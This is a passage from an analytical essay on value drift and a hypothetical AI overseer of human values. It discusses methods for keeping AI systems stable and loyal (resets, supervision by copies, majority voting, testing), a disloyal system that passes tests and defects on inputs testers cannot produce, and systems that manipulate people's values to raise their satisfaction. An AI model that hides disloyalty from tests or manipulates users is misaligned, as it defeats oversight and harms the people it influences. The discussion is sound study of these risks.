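They also point out that the scores might be exactly the same if, instead of conspiracy theories, the system gave a boy piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved. In that case, many people would favour the lessons, so we can't judge from the scores alone which changes are acceptable. Part of the reason may be that, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, their reward functions can't directly represent a person's opinion about moving from one set of values to another, such as the father's when he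 refuses the drug.

### What it could mean for drift to stay sane

An overseer that keeps people's values from drifting into madness needs some standard for what counts as madness. It could restrict how values change, restrict which values people end up with, or ask whether people would approve of the change on reflection.

In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann mainly argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, whatever the resulting values are. For example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change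 seems wrong.

Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stayed at home at any time. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the website may exploit habits that are hard to break. Ammann considers this case unclear, and treats the test as a starting point that still has to account for parenting and schools. The boy at the piano, for example, may have had no more choice than Elsa.

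A change can also pass this test at every step and still end horribly. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He accepts, meaning to give the money to the poor. The next pill then seems slightly less objectionable, and after a hundred pills he is a murderer, though nobody forced him to take any. Ammann could reply that the pills weaken Gandhi's ability to turn back, but they do so too gradually for any single pill to be clearly illegitimate.

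An overseer could handle the Gandhi case by limiting which values people can end up with, for example by forbidding any change that leaves someone willing to kill for pleasure. But somebody has to write the list of forbidden values, and a council of European bishops in 1600 would probably have put atheism on it.

Nesov's own answer is that values on reflection should set the limits. Gandhi would refuse the pills if he thought about the whole series before taking the first. The music student might approve of her change if she could learn in advance what the music was like. But it matters when the reflection takes place. Suppose each decade's people think carefully, keep 95 per cent of their parents' values and approve of the rest of the change. If lost values never returned, the share of the original values left after fifty decades would be:

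$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

Everyone would have approved of the step they took, but the first generation might have rejected the result. An overseer that consulted only the first generation would prevent that result, but it might also prevent five centuries of moral progress.

Reflection may also lead the same person to different conclusions, as it did with the lecturer and her three contracts. It therefore seems more useful for setting general limits than for judging each change in each person's values. Limits on how values change could handle most everyday cases, because people who disagree about jazz or religion can still agree that nobody should be drugged into liking jazz or becoming religious. A short list of forbidden outcomes would still be necessary for cases like Gandhi's.

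### Keeping the overseer the same

Whatever limits we set, the plan fails if the overseer's values drift. *AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways to preserve the original values of an institution that runs on AI, even if individual systems in it sometimes change.

The simplest way to keep an overseer's values stable is to reset them. An institution can store a copy of a thoroughly tested AI system and start a fresh one from it for each important or unfamiliar decision. The fresh copy has had no time to drift, and is told only what it needs to judge the case. In experiments, current models took over an investment fund from an older model that had drifted, and many of them kept drifting in the same direction. An overseer that doesn't inherit its predecessor's history may therefore be safer.

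Constant resets don't work for long projects, because an engineer who forgets the bridge every morning will never finish it. The report suggests instead having the engineer supervised by copies of the engineer that know less about the project. They couldn't check every calculation, but they could refuse to approve anything catastrophic and regularly test whether the engineer was still loyal. Because they haven't spent months on the same problem, they are also less likely to have picked up whatever changed the engineer's values.

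The remaining method is to have several systems judge the same question separately and go with the majority. If each of five judges has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that at least three have drifted is:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.009$$

Voting reduces the risk from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, but it removes only random drift. If a clever argument for cruelty would persuade one copy, it will probably persuade most of the others, and the majority will then vote for cruelty.

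Testing has a similar gap, because a disloyal system might behave well in every test and betray the institution only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as an easily checked solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. The report proposes supervising systems whenever they meet such an input. It concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to, but says it has no argument that rules out every source.

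An institution could reduce the risk further by avoiding new ideas. It could train weak AI systems to filter out troubling arguments before its judges see them, or stop philosophical research altogether. This might keep the overseer's values the same, but an overseer that refused to hear arguments would have little basis for claiming to know what people would value on reflection.

The report warns that these methods could be terrible for the AI systems themselves. Repeatedly resetting a human mind would be a serious wrong, and AI systems may matter morally too, in which case an institution that relied on resets might be a moral catastrophe. The warning is especially relevant to Nesov's overseer, which must have preferences and therefore has interests, on the view that interests depend on desires. An overseer that wanted to keep its values might welcome being reset, for the reason Omohundro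 gave. But a copy that had worked on a problem for a year might want to go on existing with what it had learnt. The report adds that what harms a human mind might not harm a very different one, and that we may be able to design systems that lose nothing when they are reset.

### Whose values the overseer would hold

People disagree about religion, family and the treatment of animals, so there may be no single set of human values for an overseer to hold. A defender of the plan can reply that the overseer could leave most questions to individuals and enforce only what nearly everyone accepts, such as a ban on coercion. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups who disagree might design AI systems together to enforce a compromise.

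This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. Suppose parents raise their daughter in a strict sect and teach her that all outsiders are damned. Her parents see this as a religious education, while her uncle thinks the same thing is happening to her that happened to Elsa. The overseer must side either with the uncle by intervening or with the parents by doing nothing.

The overseer's values might also be wrong. An overseer built in 1700 might still be protecting slavery. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The overseer would then be like a constitution that sets out how people may amend it. Letting individuals' values drift might help, because people who try out new values could discover mistakes in the old ones. An overseer in 1700 could have learnt from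 the few Quakers who already opposed slavery.

But if people can amend the overseer's values, drift in their own values can change the overseer's too. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will vote for an overseer that spreads them. The overseer could count only the votes of people whose values had changed legitimately, but then it would be choosing its own voters. No arrangement seems to let people correct every mistake in the overseer while also protecting it from every mistake of theirs. Its designers' best option might be to make amendments slow, so that a change takes effect only if people support it for several generations.

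### Whether the overseer would manipulate people

An overseer powerful enough to keep people sane could also make them easy to satisfy, and longer lives would give it a stronger incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues prove, for simple cases with a single irreversible change of values, that a system which maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction will cause the change if the person would be more satisfied on average afterwards and the system plans far enough ahead. Even if the change immediately lowered satisfaction by a million points and then raised it by only 100 points a step, the gains would make up for the loss after 10,000 steps, which an immortal would live to reach.

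Nesov's overseer needn't maximise satisfaction, so its designers could forbid it to manipulate people, but they would have to say what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how someone's values develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. This makes sense for a website, because we can roughly imagine Bob's life without it. But if one agent controls the whole world, doing nothing is also a choice, and nobody can say what people would naturally have become. Ammann's test is more useful here, because we don't need to know what Daniel would have been like in a world with no overseer to ask whether he could have stopped going to concerts.

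Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic despite these problems. People manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. This comparison is reassuring for an assistant like Alice's, which she can ignore or replace. But nobody could replace the overseer, so it would have less room for error than a friend does.

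### Hanson's doubt that AI changes the problem

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people who worry about value drift should focus on AI. He argues that human culture already allows an enormous range of values and that genetic engineering would widen it. AI systems could in principle have any values, but he expects them to take on roles close to those of people in the short run. If he is right, an overseer designed to deal with AI would be addressing a kind of drift that has always occurred between parents and children.

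Hanson accepts that AI may speed up change, but thinks this matters only to people who discount the future at an intermediate rate. Someone who cares equally about all future centuries will be troubled by drift whether it takes fifty years or five hundred, and someone who cares only about next year will ignore it either way. But suppose a woman gives each year 1 per cent less weight than the year before. She gives an event 500 years away a weight of about 0.007, and one 50 years away a weight of about 0.6. If AI made the same drift happen in 50 years instead of 500, she should care about it roughly ninety times as much. Hanson suggests that altruists should instead discount by how much the world has changed, in which case speeding everything up would make no difference.

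In a forum discussion of Hanson's argument, someone replied that human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and AI systems need not share them. Parents in almost every culture love their children, and no comparable fact limits what an AI system might come to want. This seems right about systems that have preferences, but it matters less for AI without any, which could still change people's values by what it shows them.

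Even if Hanson is right about the causes of drift, AI may change what people can do about it. Past rulers who wanted their values to last had to rely on heirs who disagreed with them and soldiers who could desert. Long life alone would not have helped them much. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. Loyal AI systems could replace both the heirs and the soldiers. That would make an overseer with stable values possible for the first time, including one whose values almost nobody shared.
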